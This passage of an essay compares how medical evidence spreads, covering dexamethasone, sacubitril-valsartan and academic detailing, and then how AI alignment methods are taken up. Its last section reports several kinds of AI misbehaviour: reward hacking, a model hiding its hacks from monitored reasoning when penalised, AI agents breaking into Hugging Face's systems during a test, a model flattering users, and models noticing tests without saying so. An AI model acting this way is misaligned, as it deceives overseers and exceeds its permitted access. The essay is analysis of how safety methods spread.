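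At the 22 network hospitals studied, dexamethasone use rose rapidly around June 22, when the RECOVERY investigators posted a draft of their paper online. Use did not rise further when a journal published the paper in July. Small community hospitals adopted the drug as quickly as large academic ones, which is unusual, since new treatments often reach specialist centres first.

The same urgency could also spread a bad treatment. In the last week of March 2020, 87% of ventilated patients in Zalocusky and colleagues' data received hydroxychloroquine or the closely related chloroquine. These old malaria drugs had been widely publicized, but no good trial supported their use. By the end of May, after safety warnings, the figure was below 5%. RECOVERY later found that hydroxychloroquine did not help. In Pittsburgh, where the committee had advised against using it outside trials, use never reached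 6%. Public attention sped up adoption in both cases, but the committee also checked whether the evidence was good enough.

Remdesivir, a patented drug sold by Gilead, spread during the same months. It shortened recovery in one large trial and received emergency authorisation in the United States in May 2020. Glasziou and colleagues report that about 35% of American hospital patients with COVID-19 were receiving it in October, when a World Health Organization trial found no effect on deaths. Use then rose to about 45% by December. Promotion may have contributed to the rise, but doctors could also have been relying on the earlier trial. Remdesivir was scarce at first, and the Pittsburgh hospitals had to allocate it by lottery from May to August, so comparing how quickly the two drugs spread would be misleading.

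Dexamethasone therefore shows that evidence can spread very quickly without a company promoting the drug. But the drug did have powerful supporters. A government helped pay for the trial, bought the drug in advance and told hospitals to use it, and hospital committees did much of the work that a sales force does for a new product.

### Sacubitril-valsartan

Novartis began selling sacubitril-valsartan as Entresto after its American approval in July 2015. The pill combines valsartan, an older ARB, with sacubitril, which slows the breakdown of hormones that relax blood vessels. Patients who have heart failure with a reduced ejection fraction take it instead of an ACE inhibitor or ARB.

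The evidence for the pill was strong. PARADIGM-HF, a trial published in 2014, compared it with the ACE inhibitor enalapril in more than 8,000 patients. The combined rate of cardiovascular death and hospital admission for heart failure was 20% lower with the new drug. Over a median of 27 months, 17.0% of patients taking the new drug and 19.8% of those taking enalapril died from any cause. American guidelines gave the drug their strongest recommendation in 2016.

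Yet few patients received it. Sangaralingham and colleagues (2018), in *Adoption of sacubitril/valsartan for the management of patients with heart failure*, used data from a large American insurer and found that fewer than 3% of patients with this type of heart failure were taking the drug during its first 18 months. Gilstrap and colleagues (2021), in *Variation in Early Diffusion of Sacubitril/Valsartan*, found that 1.9% of Medicare patients with the condition filled a prescription in 2016, 3.3% in 2017 and 4.0% in 2018. These figures include some patients who could not safely take the drug, but Gilstrap and colleagues think they were too few to change the result.

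Use was higher in some places. *Characteristics and Treatments of Patients Enrolled in the CHAMP‐HF Registry* reports that 13% of patients at American outpatient clinics were taking the drug when they joined the registry. Clinics that join a heart failure registry probably take more interest in the disease than most. HCPLive's *Subpar Prescription of Sacubitril/Valsartan a Major Barrier in Heart Failure Management* reports that even in another registry, of hospital patients, fewer than 10% of eligible patients went home with a prescription. Of the patients who went home without one, more than 90% did not fill a prescription for the drug in the following year.

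Price was an obvious obstacle. In Sangaralingham and colleagues' data, a month's supply cost the insurer an average of $328 and the patient another $71, although half of patients paid $40 or less. The typical patient paid $2 to $3 for spironolactone or an older heart failure drug. Editorialists at Massachusetts General Hospital thought high prices, and the restrictions insurers imposed because of them, were the most likely reason for the slow uptake.

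One such restriction is prior authorization, which requires the doctor to get the insurer's approval before it will pay. In 2020, 24.3% of all 4,068 Medicare drug plans required this for sacubitril-valsartan, and nearly all put the drug in a tier with higher charges for patients, according to a study summarised in Physician's Weekly. HealthDay's *Prior Authorization Leads to Decreases, Delays in Filling Heart Failure Medications* reports that patients who needed approval took about three times as long to fill a first prescription for this type of drug.

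But three-quarters of Medicare plans did not require approval, and *Practical guidance on the use of sacubitril/valsartan for heart failure* cites an estimate that 90% of eligible patients had insurance that covered the drug. Differences in what patients paid also explain little of the variation between regions. In 2018, 161 of every 1,000 eligible Medicare patients in Santa Rosa, California, filled a prescription, compared with 14 in Madison, Wisconsin. Patients in the five regions with the highest use paid an average of about $57 a month, and those in the five with the lowest use paid $75. The extreme rates may be partly due to chance, but Gilstrap and colleagues still found clear regional differences after adjusting for patients' costs and characteristics.

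Local habits probably account for some of these differences. A doctor whose colleagues already used the drug could learn from their experience. Doctors may also have hesitated to switch patients who seemed stable. Patients have to stop their ACE inhibitor 36 hours before starting the new drug, and the new drug can lower blood pressure too far. A patient who already felt well would notice little immediate benefit from the more expensive drug.

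None of these studies measured how heavily Novartis promoted the drug. Gilstrap and colleagues suggest that a marketing push in the West could explain why use grew faster there than elsewhere in 2017, but they had no data to test this. Uptake might have been even slower without sales visits. In this case, a patent, a large company and a strong trial were not enough for a fast launch.

Novartis reported that worldwide sales of sacubitril/valsartan grew from $170 million in 2016 to $7.8 billion in 2024. Wider insurance coverage, growing familiarity and promotion could all have contributed. *Ten years real-world experience with sacubitril/valsartan in patients with heart failure* still describes the drug as underused because of real and perceived obstacles.

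### Where a seller makes less difference

The three drugs asked different things of doctors and offered benefits of different sizes:

| | Spironolactone | Dexamethasone | Sacubitril-valsartan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients treated to prevent one death | About 9 over two years | About 8 on ventilators, or 25 on oxygen, over 28 days | About 36 over two years or so |
| Change in treatment | Add a drug | Add a drug | Replace a drug |
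| Follow-up | Repeated blood tests | Up to ten days in hospital | Dose changes, blood pressure checks and blood tests |

A large effect on deaths probably helped both generics. It made the news worth repeating and left less room for disputes between specialists like those that followed ALLHAT. The comparison slightly understates the benefit of sacubitril-valsartan, since PARADIGM-HF measured only its benefit over an effective older drug. But doctors deciding whether to switch a patient face that smaller gain.

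Adding a drug also seems easier than replacing one. Doctors could act on RALES and RECOVERY without concluding that they had been prescribing the wrong treatment, and no company stood to lose much as a result. Doctors had to change their first choice of drug to follow ALLHAT, and Pfizer had a best-selling drug to defend. An unpromoted treatment may therefore spread more easily when it has no promoted rival.

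These advantages are not always enough. Beta-blockers after a heart attack had them too and still spread slowly. Doctors had feared using beta-blockers, as they later feared using steroids in COVID-19. RECOVERY changed their minds about steroids within weeks because it tested them in the patients doctors were worried about, which the early beta-blocker trials had not done.

Promotion is least useful against obstacles outside the doctor's control. A sales representative can't make a patient turn up for a blood test, settle which doctor is responsible for ordering it, or do much about a high price. A high price does not always prevent fast uptake, since Celebrex and Vioxx spread rapidly despite costing far more than older painkillers. Price matters more when insurers pass much of the cost to patients or make doctors apply for approval.

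We may soon learn how much price was limiting the use of sacubitril-valsartan. Generic versions reached American pharmacies in 2025, and a lower price set by Medicare took effect in 2026, according to the USC Schaeffer Center. Cost should now be a smaller obstacle, but Novartis also has much less reason to keep promoting the drug.

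## Academic detailing: sales visits without a product to sell

Governments and hospital committees brought dexamethasone to patients within weeks, but most old, cheap drugs have no such backing. Academic detailing is an attempt to give these drugs something like a sales force, made up of clinicians with no drug company ties.

The idea dates from the late 1970s, when a US federal agency invited proposals for improving prescribing. In posts for NaRCAD, an American resource centre for academic detailing, its co-founder Avorn recalls suspecting that drug companies communicated better than academics. Companies sent trained people to talk with doctors in their offices, while academics, who often understood the evidence better, mostly lectured in darkened rooms to doctors who had chosen to attend.

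### What doctors said and what they believed

In 1982, Avorn, Chen and Hartley studied where primary care doctors got their beliefs about drugs. The source is usually hard to identify, because a doctor who believes that a good drug works could have learned it from a journal or an advertisement. The researchers therefore chose two treatments that companies and scientists described very differently. One was propoxyphene (Darvon), a prescription painkiller that was less effective than aspirin. The other was cerebral vasodilators, drugs that companies sold for senile dementia but that did not help patients.

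A doctor who relied on journals should have had a low opinion of both treatments. Soumerai and Avorn (1984), in *Efficacy and Cost-containment in Hospital Pharmacotherapy*, report that the doctors said advertisements and salespeople did not heavily influence them. Yet their beliefs about both treatments matched the commercial messages rather than the scientific ones.

The study did not trace how the doctors formed their beliefs. Some may have picked them up from colleagues, or from patients who felt better after taking a drug that did nothing. But the mismatch suggests that doctors' accounts of what influences them are unreliable. Doctors who don't realise that a belief came from marketing have no reason to look for a correction, so publishing better evidence may not be enough.

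### How a visit works

Soumerai and Avorn (1990), in *Principles of Educational Outreach ('Academic Detailing') to Improve Clinical Decision Making*, describe the method in detail. They based it on interviews with former sales representatives, videotapes of their technique, research on adult learning and persuasion, and their own trials. A programme goes roughly like this:

1. Choose a specific decision to change. In Tennessee, for example, researchers used insurance claims to find doctors who were prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to young children, whose teeth it can permanently discolour.
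2. Find out why doctors make that decision, through surveys and small discussion groups. Some doctors knew perfectly well that a drug was weak, but prescribed it because patients asked for it or as a placebo.
3. Decide whom to visit. The best candidates are doctors who prescribe a lot of the target drug and doctors whose colleagues come to them for advice.
4. Ask for the doctor's view, then present both sides. Doctors at one hospital believed a marketing claim that the antibiotic tobramycin was easier on the kidneys than gentamicin. The educators raised the dispute themselves and supplied papers that found no meaningful difference.
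5. Recommend a few clear actions and repeat them. These should include something to do instead, since it is easier to replace a habit than to drop it. Doctors who stopped prescribing vasodilators for poor circulation in the legs could hand out a printed "prescription" for walking.
6. Leave short, illustrated printed material, which Soumerai and Avorn call "unadvertisements".
7. Return to discuss how the change is going, praise progress and help with difficult cases.

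Finding out why doctors prescribe a drug matters most when they already know the facts. A doctor who prescribes a painkiller because patients demand it will not change after hearing more about how well aspirin works. For such doctors, Soumerai and Avorn's team prepared leaflets for patients and advice on handling inappropriate requests. Schwartz, Soumerai and Avorn (1989), in *Physician motivations for nonscientific drug prescribing*, also concluded that programmes need to pay more attention to doctors' attitudes and motives.

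Sales representatives use most of the same techniques, but the two kinds of visit differ in who makes them and what the visitor stands to gain:

| | Sales visit | Academic detailing visit |
|---|---|---|
| Visitor | Representative, often chosen mainly for sales ability | Usually a pharmacist, doctor or nurse |
| Training | About 14 weeks on average in a European survey | About two days for pharmacists covering three drugs, plus self-study |
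| Doctors to visit first | Those who could bring the most sales | Those with the most prescribing to improve |
| Objections | Acknowledge briefly, then play down | Discuss, with references to the evidence |
| Left behind | Gifts, free samples, brochures | Leaflets for doctors and patients |
| Visitor's pay | Usually a salary plus commission or bonuses | No reward for prescriptions |

The academic visitors needed little training because they already knew the pharmacology. They watched a former sales representative try to persuade Avorn, who played a hostile doctor, then an indifferent one, then a receptive one. They then practised on each other on camera, and finally on real doctors, who were more welcoming than the representatives' experience had suggested.

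Soumerai and Avorn also rejected the trial-like exercises that some representatives proposed. A representative would give a doctor samples of a new drug to try on a few patients and compare with other treatments, then return to hear how well it had worked. Without random assignment or blinding, the doctor could easily mistake a placebo effect for evidence that the drug worked.

Soumerai and Avorn especially criticized a scheme in which Ayerst gave doctors "frequent prescriber" bonuses for patients they put on its brand of beta-blocker. Doctors could exchange the bonuses for free flights, including to the Caribbean. Writing in January 1990, Soumerai and Avorn described the campaign as recent, so it is further evidence that companies were promoting beta-blockers while few heart attack survivors in New Jersey received them.

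### The 1983 trial

Avorn and Soumerai published the first randomised trial of their method in 1983. *Improving Drug Prescribing in Primary Care* (Soumerai, McLaughlin and Avorn, 1989) summarises the design. The investigators randomised 435 office doctors in Arkansas, New Hampshire, Vermont and Washington, DC, who were moderate or heavy prescribers of the target drugs. They wanted to reduce these doctors' prescribing of propoxyphene, vasodilators, and cephalexin, an effective but expensive antibiotic.

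The control group received nothing. A second group received only printed material, either a drug bulletin or the bulletin plus six unadvertisements. A third group received printed material and two visits from a clinical pharmacist working with a medical school.

Of the doctors assigned to visits, 92% agreed to meet the pharmacist. Over about a year, their use of the target drugs fell by 14% compared with the control group. Printed material with the same recommendations had no significant effect on its own.

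Other early studies suggested that print alone does little. Soumerai and Avorn's 1984 review covers a randomised trial in 42 veterans' hospitals, where article reprints and videotapes failed to improve drug treatment for schizophrenia. In another hospital study, a bulletin cut propoxyphene use by almost half for two weeks, but use began to rise again in the third.

In a later analysis of the 1983 trial, a second visit was associated with about twice as much change in prescribing. This may overstate the visit's effect, since doctors more willing to change may also have been more willing to meet the pharmacist again. The doctor's age, specialty and board certification made no difference to the response.

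A separate economic analysis estimated that a full-scale programme would save two to three times what it cost. The ratio was highest, about 3 to 1, among doctors who prescribed the target drugs most. They cut their prescribing of these drugs by the same percentage as other doctors, but that removed more prescriptions for the same cost per visit. A 14% cut removes 14 prescriptions from a doctor who writes 100 and fewer than three from one who writes 20.

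The investigators chose favourable conditions for the method. The target drugs were poor choices for the uses in question, and the doctors prescribed them often enough to have plenty of room to improve. The trial measured prescriptions and costs, so it can't show whether patients became healthier.

### What later trials found

Rome, Dancel and colleagues (2025), in *Academic Detailing Interventions and Evidence-Based Prescribing*, reviewed 118 studies published between April 2007 and the end of 2022. They drew their main results from the 36 studies with the lowest risk of bias, most of them randomised trials. In 25 of the 36, detailing improved at least one measure of prescribing. The table counts each measure separately, and the last column gives the median change in the share of patients treated as intended.

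| | Measures that improved significantly | Median change |
|---|---|---|
| All measures | 36 of 67 (54%) | 4.0 points |
| Visits to individual prescribers | 20 of 29 (69%) | 6.8 points |
| Groups, a mixture, or not specified | 16 of 38 (42%) | 3.0 points |
| Detailing combined with other measures | 26 of 38 (68%) | 5.4 points |
| Detailing alone | 10 of 29 (34%) | 1.6 points |

The most common addition was feedback to doctors on their own prescribing. Others included prompts in electronic records and staff who searched for patients needing a change of treatment.

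A gain of four percentage points is useful but small. In New Jersey, it would have raised the share of eligible heart attack survivors on a beta-blocker from 21% to 25%. It may be as large as the 1983 result, because the 14% fall in that trial was relative. If 30% of patients had been getting a target drug, that fall would also be about four points. An earlier Cochrane Collaboration review, covering trials up to March 2007, found a median gain of about five points.

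Rome and colleagues did not do a formal meta-analysis because the studies differed so much. The middle half of the changes ran from 0.3 to 11.3 points, so the median is a poor guide to what any one programme will achieve. Of the 36 studies, 21 were randomised trials with some concerns about bias. Avorn is one of the review's authors, and others work for Alosa Health, a non-profit that runs academic detailing programmes.

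The comparisons in the table are also weaker than they look, because nobody randomised programmes to include or leave out the extra measures. Those measures may have produced most of the effect. In an American trial on heavily marketed sleeping pills, computer alerts alone reduced prescribing about as much as alerts plus a group session.

The advantage of individual visits over group sessions is uncertain too. The differences in median change in the table could be due to chance. *Academic Detailing Compared with Group Meetings to Change Drug Prescribing*, a report on a trial of diabetes prescribing, found only three earlier studies comparing the two formats for prescribing, and only one showed a significant difference.

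The more serious challenge to the 1983 result comes from four trials in the review that compared visits with mailed material. The mailed material was guidelines in a British trial, reports on doctors' own prescribing in two Irish trials, and an educational toolkit in a trial in Connecticut nursing homes. Adding visits made no significant difference in any of them.

Some of these visits differed from those in 1983. The British trial did not target particular doctors, and a research coordinator made the Irish visits. A report on a doctor's own prescribing may also be more persuasive than a general bulletin. Still, the trials cast doubt on whether a visit is always worth its much higher cost.

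### Stopping bad prescribing and starting good prescribing

The 1983 trial tried to reduce poor prescribing. To help an unpromoted treatment spread, academic detailing has to get doctors to start prescribing it. Sorting the 36 studies by their stated goals gives a rough idea of whether it can. Fifteen interventions aimed only to reduce some kind of prescribing, and 11 succeeded. Eight aimed only to increase the use of a particular treatment or vaccine. Three succeeded, a fourth succeeded for one of three drug classes, and four failed.

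That leaves out studies with mixed goals, and the numbers are too small to be sure of a difference, but an English project with 178 general practices also suggests one. The investigators randomly assigned practices to pharmacist-led sessions of the same kind on four topics. Only the session on risky combinations of painkillers and anti-clotting drugs worked, reducing risky prescribing by just 1.1 points. Sessions on blood pressure, diabetes and blood thinners for atrial fibrillation brought no significant improvement.

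A trial of academic visits with 79 clinicians in Massachusetts also found no increase in the use of blood thinners for atrial fibrillation. But a trial that small could easily miss an effect the size of the 5% increase that Agha and Zeltzer found after a doctor accepted a meal from a company. So these results don't show that academic visits work less well than commercial ones.

Two of the successes involved more than an ordinary visit. In a Scottish trial on statins for people with vascular disease, a pharmacist also searched for patients who needed treatment, and the share of patients who reached their cholesterol target was 8.3 percentage points higher. In Argentina and Uruguay, a programme to prevent bleeding after childbirth trained birth attendants through their peers, gave them feedback and posted reminders where they worked. It increased the use of the drug oxytocin by 67.5 percentage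 points. Oxytocin is also easier to start than a long-term drug, because everyone who needs it is already in the delivery room.

In Germany, a series of group and individual sessions more than tripled the odds that heart failure patients received an aldosterone blocker such as spironolactone, although the estimate is very imprecise. The sessions did not increase the share of patients on beta-blockers or ACE inhibitors, but more patients reached the recommended doses. In Pennsylvania, a single visit to doctors, together with letters to patients, did not increase testing or treatment for osteoporosis.

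Visits may be better at changing which drug a doctor chooses than at getting untreated patients treated. The 1995 hypertension trial fits this pattern, since the visits changed which drug doctors prescribed first to patients they had already decided to treat.

A large Belgian trial gave a similar result. Bruyndonckx, Verhoeven and colleagues (2018), in *The implementation of academic detailing and its effectiveness on appropriate prescribing*, tested one topic from Farmaka, the national academic detailing service. They randomised 3,529 general practices, and the service offered half of them a visit of 15 to 20 minutes about pain relief in osteoarthritis. The visitors gave four main messages:

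- try treatment without drugs first
- if a drug is needed, start with paracetamol and keep the dose moderate
- if that isn't enough, choose ibuprofen or naproxen over other anti-inflammatory drugs
- add a stomach-protecting drug for patients at risk

Only the third message had a clear effect. The odds that a patient on an anti-inflammatory drug received one of the two recommended ones rose by 19% (95% confidence interval 10% to 29%). The only message that asked doctors to add a treatment recommended stomach-protecting drugs, and the visits did not clearly increase their use.

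Rome and colleagues rated this trial at high risk of bias. Farmaka had visited every practice beforehand, including those in the control group, so the trial measured the added effect of one more visit on a new topic. The service as a whole could have had a larger effect.

### Far fewer visitors

Academic detailing is tiny compared with commercial detailing. In the early 1980s, American companies employed about 28,000 representatives, or one for every ten office-based doctors. Each made three to eight contacts a day, for a daily total of 84,000 to 224,000. By 2016 the number of representatives had more than doubled.

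When the Belgian trial began, Farmaka had 17 academic detailers for about 4,500 general practitioners, or one for every 270 or so. Each detailer had to cover conditions from coughs to anxiety. A sales representative usually promotes two or three products in a visit and can return to the same doctor repeatedly.

Governments pay for most of the programmes. Belgium's medicines agency funds Farmaka. Avorn's *Educational outreach (“academic detailing”) to improve the quality and affordability of prescribing* lists US programmes in Pennsylvania, New York, South Carolina, Washington, DC, and New England, and one run by the Department of Veterans Affairs. Some health plans have their own. NaRCAD's blog describes the one at Kaiser Permanente, which both insures and treats its members, as the longest-running in the United States.

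In 2010 the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a federal research agency, added an $11 million contract for a nationwide programme. That is about 0.2% of what companies spent on detailing in 2016.

### Why programmes close

Australia's NPS MedicineWise, founded in 1998, was one of the best-established programmes. It combined educational visits with newsletters and feedback on prescribing. Its programmes and resources reached every general practitioner in the country, according to the Australian Medical Association's *NPS MedicineWise to cease operations*. But it depended on the federal government for most of its budget, about A$25 million a year.

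The government withdrew that funding in its March 2022 budget. *Widespread concerns flagged about NPS MedicineWise*, from the general practitioners' college (RACGP), reports that the new health minister then commissioned a review from the consulting firm Deloitte, which called the decision "appropriate". Educational visits stopped on November 30, 2022, and the organisation closed a month later. Its chair, Andrew Knight, told the limbic, a medical news site, that the change would "prove to be a poor decision".

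The money went to the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care, a government-owned body. The commission also took over the reviews that NPS regularly mailed to doctors about their own prescribing, according to *bDMARD programs to live on after NPS MedicineWise closes* (O'Rourke, 2022). AMA's *NPS MedicineWise Programs and Services Transition* reports that education programmes for health professionals had to compete for funding.

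So only the mailed reviews had secure institutional support. The 1983 trial suggests that this was a mistake, but the Irish trials, in which visits added nothing significant to mailed reports, make it easier to defend.

A single government budget decision could end the Australian visits because NPS had no other large funder. A drug company can also lay off its sales force, but while a drug is under patent, the sales from its visits help pay for them. A public programme's visits bring in no revenue, however much money they save.

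Federal support in the United States has largely collapsed. Healthcare Innovation's *AHRQ Grant Cancellations Escalate Fears Over Future of U.S. Health Services Research* reports, citing the research association AcademyHealth, that AHRQ has issued no new research grants since April 2025 and has lost about 80% of its staff. FABBS's *What is Happening at AHRQ?* (2026) adds that the agency cancelled all its open grant competitions in March 2026 and the government has proposed cutting its budget by a further 30% to 37%.

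AHRQ has also dropped a plan that could have supported this kind of outreach. In 2024 it invited applications for a "healthcare extension service", a network of state cooperatives that would help clinics put research findings into practice. In May 2025 it told applicants that it would not review their proposals, and the American Academy of Family Physicians then wrote to Congress (AAFP, 2025). The cuts at AHRQ do not directly close programmes funded by states, health plans or the veterans' department, but they leave less money for new programmes and for testing which kinds of visit work.

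### Savings that go to someone else

Funding academic detailing is what economists call a public good problem. A doctor usually treats patients with many different insurers, so a visit that changes the doctor's habits saves money for all of them, including those that paid nothing towards it. An insurer may therefore be reluctant to pay for visits even if they save more than they cost.

In Pennsylvania's programme, for example, visitors encouraged doctors to prescribe fewer proton pump inhibitors, a class of stomach-acid drugs. In the six months after the first visit, PACE, the state's drug assistance programme for older people, spent $286,000 less on these drugs for the visited doctors' patients than for patients of comparable doctors. Avorn points out that this figure excludes any savings to the state employees' health plan, Medicaid and other insurers.

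If a programme saves r times its cost and its funder receives a share s of the savings, the funder recovers its cost only when r × s is at least 1. It needs half of the savings when they are twice the cost, and a third when they are three times the cost. An insurer that covers a tenth of each doctor's patients would lose money in both cases, even though the programme saves insurers as a group more than it costs.

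Generic manufacturers face the same problem with promotion. Academic detailing should therefore be most common where one organisation pays for nearly all of a patient's care. Rome and colleagues observe that integrated health systems, such as the one for American veterans, have made the most intensive use of it. Countries with public drug insurance are in a similar position, because the government that pays for the visits also pays for most of the prescriptions.

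The calculation looks worse when visits aim to start a treatment, because the drug bill rises well before any savings from better health. A funder interested mainly in its drug budget will prefer visits that reduce prescribing. This may be one reason nearly half of the 118 studies in Rome and colleagues' review dealt with antibiotics or opioids, though both also cause serious harm when doctors overprescribe them.

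### Does the payer choose the message?

Some doctors suspect that the visits are meant to save money. *Family physicians' perceptions of academic detailing*, a Canadian study, cites interviews in which Belgian doctors complained that the information was "politically coloured and designed to cut expenses". Even so, about 90% of Belgian doctors who had used the service wanted to use it again.

The suspicion is reasonable, because cost was part of the method from the beginning. Cephalexin was a target in 1983 because of its price. Soumerai and Avorn also describe a leaflet about a hospital antibiotic that emphasised how the drug behaves in the body more than its cost. The clinical argument may have been sound, but a doctor reading the leaflet could not easily tell how much the hospital's budget had influenced the choice of topic.

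Avorn argues that governments should fund the programmes but the medical profession should control them. In his model, a team of doctors reviews the evidence and writes the recommendations, starting from how best to treat a condition. The main aim is not to reduce costs or to get doctors to follow an insurer's list of preferred drugs. He also wants every programme to disclose all financial ties that it and its authors have to drug and device makers.

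Those ties matter in practice because other businesses have adopted the name. Avorn warns that pharmacy benefit managers now sell services they call academic detailing. Much of their revenue comes from manufacturers that pay them to shift sales towards particular products.

Disclosure helps with hidden ties to industry but does little about an open conflict of interest, such as a health plan that wants to spend less on drugs. A better test is whether a programme also recommends treatments that increase its funder's costs when the evidence supports them. New York City's health department passed this test when its visitors encouraged doctors to prescribe HIV prevention pills, which were expensive at the time. But a health department has a public health goal, and an insurer under pressure to cut spending might not have chosen that topic.

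Avorn worries that AI could make payer influence harder to resist. A health system might replace its visitors with a chatbot and program it to deliver any message. The message that a newer class of diabetes drugs protects the heart and kidneys could become a warning that the drugs are expensive and that doctors should use older ones whenever possible. Avorn argues that human educators have values that nobody can change by rewriting a few lines of code. But an employer can also give a human visitor a new script, so professional control over the content matters whether a person or a chatbot delivers it. OpenEvidence, which depends on advertising, has the opposite conflict of interest.

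## AI alignment methods with and without a commercial champion

Sales visits and academic detailing exist because hundreds of thousands of doctors decide separately what to prescribe. In AI, a few companies train the most capable models, and each can make a single decision to apply an alignment method to everything it sells.

The commercial champion of an alignment method could be a developer that adopts the method because it makes the developer's model more useful to customers. Every sale of the model would then spread the method too. The champion could also be a vendor that sells the method to developers, as a drug company sells a drug.

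Nobody can measure the uptake of alignment methods as researchers did for beta-blockers, because training runs leave no equivalent of insurance claims. Developers publish long safety reports on new models, but they choose what to include and may use a method without mentioning it. Public plans don't reliably show which methods developers use either. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Anthropic's roadmap, which lists some of its highest-priority safety goals, has no goal for alignment.

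The best available measure of uptake speed is the time between a method's first publication and the first public report of its use in a deployed model. This can overstate the delay, since a company may use a method for months before describing it.

### Human feedback, the method that sold models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's preferences. People compare pairs of outputs and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each output a score, r, that predicts these choices. In the usual version, the probability that someone prefers output A to output B is

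P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If A scores one point higher than B, people should prefer A about 73% of the time. Developers then train the main model to produce high-scoring outputs, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behavior.

Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind introduced the modern form of the method in 2017, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They wanted to teach systems goals that nobody could write down as a formula. In one demonstration, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human judgements.

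The commercial value became clear when OpenAI applied the method to its language model GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues described the result, InstructGPT, in a 2022 paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For the largest model, the extra training took less than 2% of the computing that GPT-3 had needed, plus the work of about 40 contractors.

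OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default for its paying customers in January 2022. According to its later index of models, the first versions learned only by imitating highly rated answers. The first version to use full reinforcement learning came out in November 2022, days before ChatGPT, which also used it. By the end of 2023, Anthropic, Google and Meta were training chatbots with reinforcement learning too.

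The method took about five years to reach a product, even though it had the strongest commercial champion of any alignment method. For the first three of those years, OpenAI sold no language model worth training this way. Once it did, the method needed no outside promotion, because it made a small model more attractive than one over 100 times larger.

Training on approval also has a drawback that may not show up in sales figures. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had started flattering users. The company partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A method that spreads because customers like the results can be used past the point where it helps them, as happened with Celebrex and Vioxx.

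### A one-line change to training

Models that learn programming by trial and error sometimes pass the tests without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. A model that learns to do this can also begin to misbehave in unrelated situations, for example by lying about its aims. Inoculation prompting is a way to limit that spread that takes little effort. During training, the developer adds an instruction that permits the hack, such as telling the model that its only task is to make the tests pass. The model may hack just as often in training, but because the hack is allowed, the training no longer rewards it for breaking rules. The developer removes the instruction when deploying the model.

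Two research groups, one including Anthropic staff, published papers on the method in October 2025. On November 21 Anthropic published *From shortcuts to sabotage*, about its own experiments. Changing one line of the training instructions cut the wider misbehavior by 75% to 90%, although the model still hacked more than 99% of the time. Anthropic said it was already using the method to train Claude, its commercial model.

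The method went from publication to documented use in less than two months. Nobody could build a business selling it, since anyone who has read the papers can write the instruction. Dexamethasone spread through hospitals under similar conditions, as a cheap addition to existing care. The method has some commercial value, because customers don't want a coding assistant that has learned bad habits, but they can't see whether a developer used it.

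Anthropic's report is evidence of uptake at one company, which had helped invent the method. It can't show how quickly a developer with no part in the research would have adopted it.

### Leaving the model's reasoning alone

Most leading models now write out intermediate steps before they answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes this written reasoning as a boon to safety researchers, who can search it for plans that don't appear in the final answer. A developer could penalise a model for writing that it will fake a test result, but the model might then learn to stop mentioning the plan and still carry it out.

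Google found this effect by accident. In one small training run, which was not part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts was also acting on the written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng quotes, gives the results:

| | Change during the run |
|---|---|
| Signs of reward hacking in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Hacking-related words in the reasoning | Down 61% |
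| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the first figure tracks the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grading process, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) use the run to explain why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

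OpenAI had reported similar experiments in March 2025. But it had already described the practice in September 2024, when it released its first reasoning model, o1. It explained then that if it wanted to monitor the model's reasoning, it could not train that reasoning to follow company policy or please users. So OpenAI adopted the practice before publishing the main evidence for it.

No vendor can sell this restraint. It also requires little of a developer, who gives up an easy way to make the reasoning look better and has to make sure that its grading systems never see the reasoning by mistake. OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning from users, which probably made the restraint even easier, because embarrassing passages would not reach customers.

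Preserving honest reasoning is useful only if someone reads it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's report on the breach, quoted in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), OpenAI's current system for monitoring reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day earlier. The system was not running on those agents. Uptake can therefore be incomplete even inside a company that has the method and believes in it. A count of deployed models would not show this, because the main model involved was a research model.

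### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is doing from its internal activity, without relying on what it writes. Influential work on image models appeared in 2017. An early documented use in the release of a major commercial model came about eight years later, in 2025, when Anthropic used interpretability to study whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell when it was being tested. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, cited that work in a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

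Later tools are easier to use. One, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), turns a model's internal activity into ordinary text. One copy of the model learns to describe a list of internal numbers in words, and a second learns to rebuild the numbers from the description. The better the rebuilt numbers match the originals, the more information the description must contain. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the tool to find cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

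The tool requires training two extra copies of the model it explains, so the compute it needs presumably rises with the size of the model. Unlike a one-line training instruction, interpretability also requires specialist staff and access to the model's internals.

Cost was one obstacle, and another was that many of the methods did not work well enough. In December 2025 Nanda and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole models towards solving practical safety problems directly. Henry quotes their view that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours". He also searched OpenAI's report on the July breach and the one by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and neither mentioned interpretability. The investigators relied on what the agents had written and, by METR's account,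 could not even query the main model afterwards.

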